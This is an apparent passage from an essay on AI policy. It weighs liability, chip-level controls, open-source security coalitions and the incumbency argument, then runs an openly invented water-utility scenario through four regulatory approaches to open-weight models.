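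The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, expects AI policy to end up resembling fraud prevention more than arms control. Banks check customers, watch for odd transactions and limit the damage, rather than trying to keep criminals from owning computers.

Companies that host models can check their customers, as they might have done before the attacks on South Korean banks. Courts can hold companies liable for the models they modify and deploy. Gomes points to the EU's revised product liability directive, but he concedes that liability does little about misuse when no company is behind it.

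Gomes relies mainly on hardware. He would have new AI chips keep signed records of large training runs, check in regularly with an oversight body, and tie the most capable models to approved machines so that nobody can copy them freely. The records would be useful. The last rule is hard to reconcile with a defence of open weights, because a model that runs only on approved machines is hardly open. It also would not stop people from running models whose weights are already public on old chips that lack the controls. He would apply the rule only above a compute threshold near the current frontier, which GLM-5.3 would very probably not reach. The scheme also needs the cooperation of a few chip companies, while China is building its own chips.

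Defence has made more progress, at least for software. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* describes at least five coalitions that companies and foundations announced within about two months in 2026, and Gold Eagle, an American government programme to collect reports of flaws and get the flaws patched. Open-source maintainers needed help with the growing number of reports. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws.

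IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, a project that tries to supply the missing labour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that the project has repaired more than 400 flaws in Java libraries since June. The count is Red Hat's own, and selected business customers get the best service, but the total nearly equals the number of patches that Anthropic's dashboard showed in September for all the company's open-source reports.

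Open models can help with this work. By Z.ai's figures, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. That was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse than both at turning flaws into attacks. This combination is good for defenders, although finding flaws was not what held Glasswing back.

Defence works much less well against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to give to everyone. Screening DNA orders and stockpiling equipment are still worth doing because they help whichever model the attacker used. But if a capability is dangerous enough and defence is slow enough, people have to keep it from spreading for as long as they can, and that job falls to developers again. Defenders also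 pay for a risk that somebody else created. A small hospital gains little from the release of a powerful open model and may have to hire a security team because of it.

Supporters of this approach often add the political argument that a category built around a few firms favours those firms. The companies in the category advise on the rules and can easily afford to follow them. A $5 million review is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue but would take a tenth of the revenue of one with $50 million. Grogan argues that heavy spending on training made the barrier to entry look higher than it was. He relies partly on the misleading figure of under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1, so he probably understates the barrier.

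The objection that frontier rules protect incumbents is strong against restricting open weights but weak against keeping the category for the leading developers. Compute thresholds exempted R1 and put duties on the leaders, so laws that use them handicap incumbents, if anything. The revenue conditions in California and New York have the same effect. A mandatory review of open weights would favor incumbents, because it would burden the cheapest competitors of the companies that asked for it.

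### One case under the four proposals

Suppose an American company trains a model that can break into the control systems of small water utilities. The company keeps the model off the market and tells the government about it. Four months later, a Chinese start-up announces an equally capable model, trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and promises to publish the weights in two weeks. There are 1,000 vulnerable utilities, and engineers can secure 100 a month. All these numbers are invented.

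If the government **keeps the category for the leaders**, the system works as intended for the first model. The American company has tested it, so the engineers start at once and secure 450 utilities in the four and a half months before the Chinese model's weights are released. No duty applies to the Chinese model, because it took too little compute and came second. Its release leaves the other 550 utilities exposed.

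If governments **widen the category**, the start-up has to run worst-case tests. It discovers what its model can do and puts it in the yellow zone. If it then waits two more months while security partners use the model, the engineers reach 650 utilities. But this depends on the developer accepting the rules or a Chinese regulator enforcing them. If the start-up publishes on schedule, the engineers again reach 450.

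**Restriction** has the same range of effects. A reviewer in Beijing could hold the weights back until every utility was safe, though this would also keep the model from everyone who wanted it for something harmless. A reviewer in Washington could only tell American websites to take the files down and American companies not to use them. Honest users would mostly comply, but an attacker would need only one copy from anywhere in the world, so 550 utilities would still be exposed, perhaps to somewhat fewer attackers.

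If the government **puts its effort into defence** and doubles the number of engineers, they secure 900 utilities in the same four and a half months, without any help from the start-up. They are also better prepared for the next open model, whoever makes it. But they have that much time only because somebody was watching the American company. If they first hear of the danger when the start-up announces its model, they have two weeks and secure only 100 utilities, even with twice the staff.
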